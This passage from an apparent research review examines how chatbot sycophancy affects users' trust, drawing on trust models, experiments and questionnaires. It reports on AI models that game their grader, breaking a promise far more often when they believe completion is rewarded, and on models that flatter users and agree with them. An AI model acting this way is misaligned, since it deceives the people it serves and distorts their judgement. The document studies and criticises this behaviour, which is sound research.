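A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another copy on documents claiming the reverse. They then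 gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned the grader would reward. Keeping a promise is a standard example of integrity, so anyone who saw only the 9% result might have thought the late version had a good deal of integrity.

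Højmark and colleagues studied coding and alignment tasks, so their results don't show that chatbots agree with users for this reason. They note that a model can keep earning high reward without any notion of a grader. In a test by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, models shifted towards the user's false belief about as much when only a private grader would see the answer. This also suggests that ordinary agreement may be more like a habit than a strategy. Habit and strategy are equally unsuitable for the user's purposes, because approval has shaped the answer in both cases.

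### Why the same aid can look honest

Maya does not see Tom's conversation. In hers, the aid says throughout that she was right, so it is consistent on the evidence she has. It also appeals to a principle she already holds, so it easily passes Mayer and colleagues' test of acceptable principles.

People also tend to think that their own view of a dispute is the fair one, so they see a judge who shares it as impartial and one who questions it as biased. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found this pattern in political discussions. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants and covered gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that one chatbot was told to validate the person's perspective,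 while another was told to question their beliefs and open them up to alternatives. People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

Neither chatbot was impartial, since both took a position relative to the user before the conversation began. The third experiment separated the facts the chatbots presented from the validation or disagreement they expressed. The one-sided selection of facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. An outsider would call this selection biased, but people seem to have overlooked the bias when the facts were on their side.

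The same thing can happen on technical questions where some answers are better than others. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners solved problems with chatbots that were either high or low in sycophancy. They did not rate the two significantly differently for helpfulness or reliability, although they thought the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas and improved their work more. They attributed any differences they noticed between the replies to the task or to how they had worded their prompts. One participant wrongly believed that a model could not be overfitting, or learning the quirks of its training data, because it had only six features. When the less sycophantic chatbot corrected this, the participant kept the belief and rated the chatbot low for reliability because it had disagreed.

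### Moral trust in an affirming chatbot

Cheng and colleagues directly measured how agreement affects perceived integrity in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or condemned what they had done. Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong in all four. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns.

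In the first and third experiments, moral trust, or belief in the AI's integrity, was 6 to 9% higher with the affirming replies than with the disapproving ones, and performance trust was 6 to 8% higher. The second experiment also found increases in both, and it varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. Moral trust was 1.09 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 7, when participants attributed identical words to a person, which is more than the 0.68 points that affirmation added.

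The increase is modest, and some of it may reflect perceived benevolence, because the moral-trust score also covers goodwill and being considerate. But the replies that gained this trust were bad for people's judgment. After the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

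A fair judge would normally consider both sides. The affirming chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving one did, yet some participants called it objective, fair or honest. Cheng and colleagues write that people did so frequently, but in an analysis in their preprint, such praise was uncommon and about equally frequent for both chatbots. About 7% of the written reflections on affirming AI mentioned objectivity or lack of bias, compared with 8% of those on disapproving AI, and the difference was not significant.

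In the live experiment, the affirming chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite. The second chatbot would have condemned even a blameless user, so it was no more independent than the first. Without a neutral chatbot, nobody can tell how much affirmation raised moral trust and how much condemnation lowered it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often read supposedly neutral replies as implicit approval.

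Much of the difference may come from the condemnation, since trust in Naveed and Fain's study fell with a more independent model but did not significantly rise with a more sycophantic one. But their default version was not neutral either. It agreed with the user between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would mean the user's stated view had no effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did include a neutral chatbot, but measured whether people felt understood rather than their moral trust.

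Affirming a user's actions is also slightly different from agreeing with the user's opinion. Cheng and colleagues point out that when someone admits to doing wrong, an aid can contradict them by saying they did what was right for them, which flatters them. Affirmation and agreement probably coincided in most of the conflicts people described, but the experiments tested whether people trust an aid that takes their side, not whether they trust one whose opinion follows theirs.

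### When compliments arouse suspicion

Sun and Wang varied agreement more precisely, in chatbot discussions of self-driving cars. Their adaptive chatbots opened with the same balanced overview as the others and did not argue for a side until the participant had stated a view. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed by answering whether its replies felt artificial or insincere and whether it was pretending in order to please its users. These questions come close to measuring honesty, and so integrity. The table gives the average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale, where higher means more authentic.

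| Chatbot's manner | Kept a balanced stance | Adapted its stance to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adapting to the user made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and a neutral one seem more authentic. The two effects nearly cancelled out on average, so a study that didn't separate complimentary from neutral chatbots would have shown no effect of adaptation on perceived honesty.

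Sun and Wang suggest that one friendly signal passes as sincere, but several together make people suspect a strategy. Participants' comments fit this explanation. Twenty-six people who had used the complimentary, adaptive chatbot were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A man who had used the neutral, adaptive chatbot noticed that it seemed to agree with him, but thought this was because he was making good points. The same instructions had produced the agreement in both chatbots, but these two participants explained it in opposite ways. People also reported less trust in chatbots they found obsequious, which fits the same pattern.

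The results for trust are less direct than those for authenticity. Sun and Wang estimated how adaptation affected trust through perceived authenticity, and found that it lowered trust in this way when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it when the chatbot was neutral. For trust in the chatbot's competence and reliability, the estimated difference in this effect between the two manners was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.01), which barely excludes zero.

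But adaptation also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which raised their trust in the chatbot's competence. Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social being, which raised trust too. A complimentary, adaptive chatbot therefore gained trust in two ways and lost it in a third, and these estimates do not show the total effect.

Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner. For qualities such as warmth and encouragement, they rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81. It is a little surprising that such a small difference could reverse the effect of agreement, and the result needs replicating.

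Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, which also varied tone, provides some support. Its published coefficients imply that affirmation raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply was neutral and machine-like, but by only about 0.04 when it was warm and human-like. The confidence interval for this difference also nearly reaches zero. Still, two quite different experiments suggest that agreement raises perceived integrity most when the tone is plain, which is also how people expect an impartial expert to talk.

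### How users find out

People who notice that an aid is seeking agreement usually need to see more than one answer to do so. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found four main ways users detected sycophancy.

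One method is to look for stock praise, such as a reply that opens by calling an ordinary question brilliant. This is the only one of the four that works on a single reply, but it detects flattery rather than agreement-seeking, so it would miss an aid that agreed in a plain tone.

The other methods require something to compare ChatGPT's answer with. Some users tested it with things they already knew. One proposed weak business ideas on purpose, and it supported all of them. Another pretended to be a different person. Some compared its answers with those of other chatbots, search engines, books or earlier versions of ChatGPT. Others noticed that it reversed its answer when they asked the same question differently. Maya could try this by retelling the quarrel as if she were Tom.

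Users who discovered inconsistency often reacted as Mayer and colleagues would predict. One said that ChatGPT accepted every correction, even when the user was wrong, so its evaluations were impossible to trust. Another had pursued a project largely because ChatGPT encouraged it, and gave up after concluding that the encouragement was flattery. This user became less confident in both their own work and ChatGPT.

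It is hard to say how common such reactions are. Noshin and colleagues estimate from word counts that about 1.3% of the discussion concerned loss of trust, and that positive and negative feelings about sycophancy and similar behaviour were about equally common, at 10.0% and 9.5%. Some people who welcomed it were dealing with trauma or isolation and valued the support. People who post about a chatbot's flattery have already noticed it, so the forum provides evidence of how users detect sycophancy but not of how many fail to.

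Telling users that a chatbot tends to agree with them might save them from having to work it out themselves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,610 people, who each discussed a real personal conflict with the same affirming chatbot. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner throughout the conversation. The second group's banner only identified the chatbot as AI. The third group's warned that the chatbot might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong. The fourth group saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

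The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the two fuller warnings changed people's answers compared with no label.

| What people rated | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity of the chatbot | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
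| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Moral trust fell, which suggests that people's belief in the chatbot's integrity had partly depended on not knowing how it worked. In Lee and See's terms, they used the banner as information about process. The changes were small, perhaps because the banner warned that the chatbot might agree wrongly but did not show that it had.

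The warnings did not significantly change how much people felt the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them. A user can evidently doubt an aid's honesty a little and still feel cared for, so the same information about agreement can affect perceived integrity and perceived benevolence differently.

The warnings also did not detectably weaken the chatbot's influence, though the confidence intervals do not rule out a small reduction, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, in people's belief that they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may influence people by making them feel understood, which the warnings left alone, or that people may accept that a chatbot misleads others while doubting that it misleads them.

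In both trust models, trust affects behaviour. If people trust an aid less but it sways them just as much, some of its influence must not depend on trust. The second experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests this can happen. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their view of the conflict no less.

### Value congruence under two headings

When the aid tells Maya that flatmates owe each other quiet before an exam, it seems to share her values. Trust researchers call this match value congruence. Sitkin and Roth proposed it as a basis of trust in 1993, comparing an employee's values with the organisation's. In their trust models, Mayer and colleagues include it in integrity, while Lee and See include it in purpose.

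Each choice is reasonable. Shared values are connected with integrity because people most readily accept principles they already hold, and with purpose because someone who shares a person's values will probably also want similar outcomes.

The two choices conflict, however, with the usual matching of the models, which pairs integrity with process and benevolence with purpose. If that matching held throughout, value congruence would fall under process rather than purpose in Lee and See's model. Suppose that Maya thinks better of the aid because it shares her view of what flatmates owe each other. A researcher who follows Mayer and colleagues would record this reaction as higher perceived integrity. One who follows Lee and See would record it as a better view of the aid's purpose, and someone translating that result back into the older model would call it benevolence.

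Whether agreement belongs to integrity or to benevolence therefore depends partly on which model the researcher has adopted and partly on what the aid agrees about. The user learns something about the aid's apparent competence when it confirms that a notice period is two months, and something about its apparent values when it endorses a principle.

Users also explain agreement in terms of both process and purpose. Some of the Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues blamed sycophancy on training that rewards replies people like, which is a process explanation. Others thought OpenAI had designed the sycophancy to keep people using the product, which is a purpose explanation. A few held users responsible, because the model reflects back what they give it. The same behaviour could therefore lower one person's opinion of how the model works and another's opinion of why it exists.

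Agreement-seeking can both raise and lower perceived integrity. It makes an aid's principles seem more acceptable, but it also makes the aid inconsistent, which lowers perceived integrity once somebody notices. Mayer and colleagues consider only the overall level of perceived integrity. For an agreement-seeking aid, it also matters what that perception is based on. Suppose Maya and a friend both rate the aid 5 out of 7 for integrity. Maya likes its principles and does not know that it changes them to suit the listener. Her friend likes the principles less but has checked that the aid applies them to everyone. If they both then read what the aid told Tom, Maya learns why it agreed with her, and her friend realizes that the check was inadequate.

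## What trust questionnaires can detect

Maya and her friend gave the aid the same integrity rating for different reasons, but a questionnaire would record only the ratings. Much of the evidence on trust in chatbots comes from such ratings, so what researchers can learn about agreement depends on the questions they ask.

In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) turned the 1995 model into statements about a company's top management, which employees rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Chancey and colleagues (2017) adapted Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire on trust in computers to cover Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) used words that people associate with trust to develop seven statements about trust and five about distrust. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study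 Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* reprints the statements by Jian and colleagues and by Madsen and Gregor.

The items in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) are single words and short phrases, which Malle and Ullman chose by having people sort trust-related terms into groups (*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, 2023). Its two broad scores are the performance trust and moral trust that Cheng and colleagues reported. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the 20 items of the current version. The first version has 16 items, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). It has no benevolence subscale, so a study that used it could record a chatbot's apparent kindness only indirectly, for instance as sincerity.

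| Questionnaire | Score | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer and Davis | Ability | "Top management is well qualified" |
| | Benevolence | "Top management will go out of its way to help me" |
| | Integrity | "Sound principles seem to guide top management's behavior" |
| Chancey and colleagues (Madsen and Gregor's wording) | Performance | "The system performs reliably" |
| | Process | "It is easy to follow what the system does" |
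| | Purpose | "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct" |
| Jian and colleagues | Trust | "The system is dependable" |
| | Distrust | "The system is deceptive" |
| MDMT, current version | Performance trust (reliable, competent) | "predictable", "skilled" |
| | Moral trust (ethical, transparent, benevolent) | "principled", "candid", "kind" |

### The missing question about disagreement

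None of these items, including Madsen and Gregor's originals, covers whether the trustee would disagree when the user is wrong. "Candid" comes closest, since a candid adviser gives unwelcome opinions, but a user may also call an aid candid for agreeing bluntly. The statement about unusual advice covers only whether the user would believe such advice, not whether the aid would give it.

Mayer and Davis's survey includes a better question, but outside the trust scales. To measure whether employees thought their performance reviews were accurate, they asked whether being liked by the supervisor was important to the review, and counted a "yes" against accuracy. The question is about whether a verdict depends on something that should not affect it. Yu and Rau asked a similar question about an AI assistant, but as part of measuring sycophancy, not trust.

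An agreement-seeking aid can also score well on some items. One of Mayer and Davis's benevolence items is "My needs and desires are very important to top management". Someone who writes a resignation letter late at night may need to wait but want to send it, and an aid that encourages sending it could earn a high rating for serving the desire alone. An integrity item measures whether employees like top management's values, and it is easy to agree with when those values are copied from the employees' own.

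Someone who discovers that a chatbot always agrees may rate it higher on items about predictability, even though they have found a fault. One of Madsen and Gregor's process statements is about knowing what will happen the next time one uses the system. This person knows the chatbot will agree, so the process score could rise. The MDMT items "predictable" and "consistent" could also raise the chatbot's performance score, even though the person now considers it insincere.

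The purpose score has a different weakness, in that none of its items covers why the designers built the system, which is how Lee and See define purpose. Chancey and colleagues based the score on Madsen and Gregor's "faith" items, which concern believing a system without being sure that it is right. A user who thinks a company made its chatbot agreeable to keep customers cannot record that opinion. Jian and colleagues do ask about intent, but in a single statement about being suspicious of the system's "intent, action, or outputs", so a high rating does not show which of the three the user suspects.

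Researchers also choose which subscales to use. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) notes that the MDMT's performance items are central to trust in automation, while its moral items are better suited to robots. A researcher who classed a chatbot as automation might leave out the moral items and miss any effect of agreement on perceived honesty. The MDMT also lets people answer "Does Not Fit". If people who think a machine can't be sincere choose this option, the sincerity score will reflect only the answers of those who think it can.

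A question about disagreement would fill part of the gap, but users could answer it only from what they had seen. The tenant whose two aids both gave the correct notice period would have no reason to answer differently for each.

### Two scales that are only weakly related

*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the Jian and Chancey scales measure the same thing. Factor analysis looks for groups of items that people answer in similar ways, which suggests that each group reflects a single attitude. The multilevel version separates differences between people from changes in one person's answers across trials. The data came from four experiments in which 129 students worked on a simple flight simulation, helped by an imperfect alarm system, and filled in both questionnaires.

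Both scales separated into the factors their users expect: performance, process and purpose in the Chancey scale, and trust and distrust in the Jian scale. But overall scores on the two scales were only weakly related. Jian's trust factor predicted all three Chancey factors, with small to medium effects, while its distrust factor predicted none.

The results of some of these experiments depended on the choice of scale. In one, people reported more trust when doing three tasks at once than when doing two, but only on the Jian scale. In another, task difficulty affected trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale.

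Similar conflicts could easily arise in research on sycophancy, because an agreeable chatbot may make people more confident in it and more suspicious of it at the same time. Suppose that agreement raises each of Jian's seven trust items by 0.5 points and each of the five distrust items by 0.7 points. Researchers who reverse the distrust items and add everything up will find

7 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.7 = 0

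and may conclude that agreement had no effect. The Chancey scale, which has no items about deception or suspicion, might show only the increase in confidence.

Combining all 12 items is still an accepted practice. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* did so in a study of trust in AI systems described in short scenarios, and reported an internal consistency of 0.94 out of 1. This means the answers tended to go together in that sample, but it does not establish that trust and distrust are opposites. By contrast, *The dimensionality of trust relevant constructs in four institutional domains* reported that positive and negative attitudes were often distinguishable in surveys about the police, local and state government, and natural resources.

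Yamani and colleagues' result is a limited guide to chatbots because their participants used an alarm that could not flatter anyone, so the distrust items about deception may have seemed irrelevant. Also, even if scores on two scales are only weakly related across people, the same change in a chatbot can shift both. Still, the result means researchers can't assume that a finding on one scale would hold on the other. Different trust questions might therefore explain part of why onlookers seemed more distrustful of sycophantic chatbots than users did. Giving both sets of questions to both groups would help settle this.

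### The halo problem

A halo effect occurs when a general impression of someone affects judgments of their specific qualities. A person who enjoyed talking to a chatbot may rate it higher on everything, including qualities they have no evidence about. If a pleasant exchange raises scores on every subscale, similar gains in moral trust and performance trust do not show that agreement affected judgments of honesty and competence separately.

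The invented ratings below, on a 7-point scale, show how a halo would differ from a real effect on perceived benevolence. The last row is a control because both aids reply at the same speed.

| What people rate | Neutral aid | Agreeable aid, halo only | Agreeable aid, benevolence effect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Integrity | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
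| Average of these three | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Speed of replies | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

A study that published only the average would report a gain of 0.5 in both cases. The separate scores show the difference, because benevolence gains no more than ability under a halo but 1.5 points more in the last column. Subtracting the ability gain from the benevolence gain removes the halo if the halo raises both scores equally. It may not, because a vague word like "kind" leaves more room for a general impression than a question about speed does.

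Equal gains don't prove a halo either. Agreement might raise all three ratings by about the same amount for separate reasons: perceived ability because the aid's answers match the user's, benevolence because the user feels supported, and integrity because the aid endorses the user's principles. The speed rating would then stay at 5.0, which is why a control question is useful. People may also reason from one quality to another. Someone who believes an aid cares about them has some reason to expect it to be honest, and this inference would look like a halo in the ratings.

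Cheng and colleagues found gains of about the same size in moral and performance trust, as would be expected from a halo effect. High correlations between subscales are common. Malle and Ullman report that correlations between MDMT subscales are often above 0.50, and that analyses usually find two underlying factors instead of five. Mayer and Davis found correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 between ability, benevolence and integrity. A model with separate factors for these three and for trust still fitted their data significantly better than a single-factor model, so the employees evidently distinguished the qualities to some extent.

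Subscales can also move separately when people learn something specific. In Ullman's doctoral research, information about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence rating more than its other ratings, and changed that rating more than information about reliability or sincerity did. In the earlier *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle gave 798 people scenarios in which a robot's behaviour changed for better or worse on one of four dimensions, to see whether the matching subscale would change. Agreement is harder to link to one subscale than an explicit act of kindness is, because it could be a sign of several qualities at once.

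The subscales based on Lee and See's model can also behave differently from one another. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, had 88 people work with an alarm that was right 60% or 90% of the time. The purpose score mediated the effect of false alarms on how readily people responded to a warning, and the process score mediated their effect on how far people relied on the alarm's silence. Both results appeared only in the group for whom mistakes carried a high risk. This is a reason for caution about sycophancy experiments in which participants risk nothing by trusting the chatbot.

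Some of the evidence on chatbots looks more like an effect on perceived benevolence than a general halo effect. Affirmation raised ratings of emotional support but not of information, and in the Social Sycophancy Scale's samples, uncritical agreement was associated with perceived empathy but not with trust. A general halo should have raised the information and trust ratings as well.

### When trust rises but its causes stay hidden

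Mayer and Davis's study also shows that the subscales may reveal little about why trust has changed. They surveyed workers at a small plastics manufacturer three times over 14 months. Between the second and third surveys, the company introduced a new system of performance reviews. Employees now rated themselves and had to meet their supervisor to reconcile their rating with the supervisor's before the supervisor submitted a review.

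Among 22 employees who had been through a new review, average trust in top management rose from 2.87 to 3.24 out of 5. Among 57 who had not yet had their annual review, it rose only from 2.94 to 2.97. But none of the three factors rose significantly more in the first group than in the second. Mayer and Davis conclude that people combine the factors in their own ways, so small changes in several can add up to a change in trust. With only 22 people in one group, the study could also have missed a real change in a single factor.

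The new system made employees' own opinions a formal part of their evaluation. Employees who had used it thought the reviews were more accurate, but Mayer and Davis could not check whether ratings or pay rises had also become more generous. Trust may have risen because supervisors judged the work better, or partly because their judgments moved closer to what employees already thought of themselves. Lu and Yin's finding that participants considered a model more accurate when it agreed with them suggests that ratings of accuracy would not distinguish these explanations, and the questionnaire had no item that could.

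### Whether integrity matters more than benevolence

If agreement raises one factor more than the others, its effect on trust depends on how much that factor counts. Lalot and Bertram (2024), in *When the bot walks the talk*, examined this for chatbots in two pilot studies with 313 people and a main study with 1,001. Participants saw example conversations with Conversea, a fictional chatbot, and imagined using it themselves. Some saw a personalised version that, for example, addressed the user by name and referred to earlier conversations.

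In research by Lalot and Bertram at the University of Basel, perceived ability and integrity predicted trust in a chatbot. *Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025), a university article about the research, reports that integrity mattered more than benevolence, which was less important as long as the other two were present. The results for personalisation fit this pattern fairly well. Personalisation made the chatbot seem more benevolent and more able, but not significantly more honest or principled, and it did not significantly raise trust. People were still more willing to use the personalised chatbot, which the researchers attribute to its seeming more human.

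Agreement might similarly make a chatbot seem caring and attractive to use without making people trust it much more. But Lalot and Bertram did not vary agreement, and people imagining a conversation may care less about kindness than people who are upset and asking for advice. In Kern's article, Lalot warns against chatbots that endorse everything a user says, but this is a recommendation, not a result of the experiment.

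Benevolence mattered more among Mayer and Davis's employees. With the other factors held constant, a one-point difference in perceived integrity went with a 0.29-point difference in trust, compared with 0.24 for benevolence and 0.14 for ability. Employees' pay and prospects depend on whether their managers care about them, which may explain why benevolence mattered nearly as much as integrity.

The halo problem makes all such comparisons less certain. In the third survey, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.78, so only about 39% of the variation in one was independent of the other (1 − 0.78² ≈ 0.39). Estimates of their separate importance depend on that 39%, and small differences in wording or in the sample can shift the estimated importance from one to the other.

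A firmer answer would come from an experiment that varied only agreement and scored ability, benevolence and integrity separately. Lalot and Bertram measured the three factors but varied personalisation. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the chatbot took the user's side, but their moral-trust score combined goodwill with integrity. The warning-label experiment measured feeling cared for and moral trust separately, but all its participants talked to the same affirming chatbot.

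## Whether trust models need a new antecedent

Such an experiment would also help show whether ability, benevolence and integrity can explain trust in an agreement-seeking aid, or whether the models need another antecedent. In Mayer and colleagues' model, an antecedent is something the trustor perceives, so a new one would have to be a belief about the aid, such as the belief that it would speak up if the user were wrong. Agreement-seeking itself doesn't qualify, because many users never learn that their aid seeks agreement.

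### What a fourth factor would have to do

A new factor needs its own definition. If "independent" meant only "competent and honest", the word would add nothing. The factor must also be able to vary while ability, benevolence and integrity stay fixed. Mayer and colleagues hold those three factors to the same standard, arguing that they may be related but are separable.

Finally, the factor has to help predict trust beyond what the other three predict. Colquitt, Scott and LePine, in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, pooled earlier studies to examine similar questions about the existing factors, including which relate most strongly to trust. Adding almost any question to a statistical model slightly improves its fit to the sample used to build it. A useful factor should also improve predictions for new people, and by enough to justify a longer questionnaire.

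### How the list has changed before

Researchers have revised the list several times. Dietz and Den Hartog (2006), in *Measuring Trust Inside Organisations*, count predictability as a fourth quality. It clearly varies separately from the other three, since a manager can be predictably generous or predictably cruel. But for the same reason, we can infer little about trust from predictability alone, as with the boss who always punishes bad news. Predictability also overlaps with integrity in Mayer and colleagues' model and with performance in Lee and See's.

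Most research on information systems had measured trust in people or firms, such as an online vendor. In *Trust in a specific technology*, McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011) argued that trust in the technology itself also matters, and they replaced the three human qualities with functionality, helpfulness and reliability. This avoids attributing goodwill to software, but it doesn't help with agreement-seeking, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone can still have every feature its users need, offer help at any hour and never crash.

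Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, kept three factors but adapted them to AI. Ability is what the AI can do. Intention benevolence is the goodwill behind its creation. Process integrity is how well its way of reaching decisions suits the user's goal, including whether it is "optimizing for the right goal". A chatbot that has learned to win approval falls short on process integrity, so their list already covers this fault, whether or not users notice it.

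In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) discuss sycophancy under motivated trust, the tendency to trust a system because doing so suits one's goals. They note that people search for information in ways that favour their existing beliefs, and that sycophantic tools can make this worse. They treat performance and morality as the two main dimensions of trust. Morality includes sincerity, which they think deserves more attention now that chatbots can produce falsehoods.

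Du and colleagues give sycophancy its own model, in which the "antecedents" are causes of sycophancy, such as training objectives and signals from the user, not causes of trust. Both works treat sycophancy as affecting users' judgments, and neither presents independence as a separate basis of trust.

### Fitting agreement into the existing factors

The simplest answer is to add no new antecedent. Mayer and colleagues had already absorbed Butler's ten conditions of trust, including receptivity, into their three factors. When a quality fitted two factors, they divided it between them. For example, Mishra had proposed openness as a dimension of trust, and they connected openness with people in general to integrity and openness with the trustor to benevolence.

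Agreement can be split in the same way, according to whether the aid confirms the user's facts, takes the user's side or endorses the user's principles. In a footnote, Mayer and colleagues compare the three factors with those in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which bases a speaker's credibility on intelligence, character and goodwill.

This method is weak because it can fit almost any quality under an existing factor. Reliability already falls under different factors in the two models, and Lee and See put openness under process without splitting it. If two teams can put the same quality under different factors, finding a factor for agreement does not prove that the three factors capture everything important about it.

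A defender of the three factors can accept this and still argue that it doesn't matter which factor agreement falls under, as long as a user's ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity predict that user's trust. A fourth rating would then be redundant, however agreement affected the other three. This claim is testable, and it would fail if people rated two advisers equally on all three factors but placed more trust in the one who agreed with them.

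### An adviser who always comes round

Suppose that Ines is a financial adviser who knows her subject, cares about her clients and never says anything she doesn't believe. However, she finds her clients' opinions very persuasive. When a client is keen to invest in a friend's restaurant, Ines thinks it over and sincerely concludes that it is a good investment, but when another client is nervous about the same restaurant, she sincerely concludes that it is too risky.

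Ines seems to have all three of Mayer and colleagues' qualities. Her principles are consistent even though her conclusions vary from client to client, because she always tries to do her best for the client and to give her real opinion. She is also sincere, so studying sincerity more, as Everett and colleagues want researchers to do, would not expose her weakness. She lacks independence of judgment, which is the most natural candidate for a fourth factor.

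One can object that Ines simply lacks ability. Mayer and colleagues define ability broadly enough to cover her weakness, since a good financial adviser has to be able to resist bad arguments. Ability in their model also varies by domain, so a client might trust Ines when asking an open question but not after stating an opinion.

This objection works if ability means everything that makes advice useful, but not if it means only how often the adviser is right, as an invented example shows. A client answers a series of yes-or-no questions and gets about 80% right. One adviser is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the client's. Ines always ends up agreeing with the client, so she is right 80% of the time too.

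The client and the independent adviser are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68). In the other 32% of cases they disagree, and the client knows to look further. If the client then always finds the right answer, the client will be right in 96% of cases overall. Ines never gives her client such a warning, so her client stays at 80%.

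Both advisers are equally accurate, but only one tells the client anything new. Independence can therefore vary while accuracy stays fixed. A client who rated Ines as "skilled" or "well qualified" would be correct, but the ratings would not reveal the problem.

The case for independence as a fourth factor is weaker for predicting trust. The Social Sycophancy Scale's measure of uncritical agreement, which is close to the opposite of perceived independence, had almost no correlation with trust. Opposing effects may have cancelled out, but the result doesn't directly support adding a fourth factor.

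### A property of the pair

Independence also doesn't guarantee that an adviser's errors differ from the client's. An adviser who learned from the same misleading textbook as the client will repeat the client's mistakes even if the client has no influence on them. The 94% in the example depended on how the two people's errors were related, so the missing factor might belong to the pair and not to the trustee alone.

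Agreement-seeking can be a property of the aid alone, even though agreement involves two parties, just as sugar is soluble even though it dissolves only in a liquid. An aid that gives way to everyone has a tendency of its own, which researchers can measure by averaging over many users and questions.

However, the average may be a poor guide for a particular user. Someone who asks open questions gives the aid no opinion to follow, and a user who states opinions freely but is nearly always right will seldom get a bad answer. Agreement-seeking does most harm to people who are often wrong and say what they think before asking.

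*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) treats all trustworthiness as relative in this way. It defines a system's actual trustworthiness as how well its characteristics meet a particular person's standards for a particular task. In one example, a person with light skin and a person with dark skin both require a skin-cancer detector to be 90% accurate. The detector is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so it meets only the first person's standard.

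The 1995 model is partly relative to the trustor too, because benevolence is goodwill towards this trustor and integrity requires principles that this trustor accepts. An agreement-seeking aid could therefore be less trustworthy for some users than for others, and the models would not need a new kind of factor to explain the difference.

In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee propose a larger change. They take the pair of person and machine as the smallest unit to study, and they want to measure responsivity, a machine's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. They argue that earlier research on trust in automation mostly assumed supervisory control, in which a person oversees a capable machine doing a well-defined task. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*,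 makes the same point about trust questionnaires, including those by Chancey, by Jian and by Malle and Ullman.

Their project team listed 15 issues that could affect an operator's trust and grouped them under five criteria:

| Criterion | What a responsive machine does | How an agreement-seeking aid might score |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Has the resources for its task, and says in good time when it lacks them | Depends on the aid |
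| Human-centred | Anticipates the person's needs and preferences, and notices what they have missed | High on preferences, low on what they have missed |
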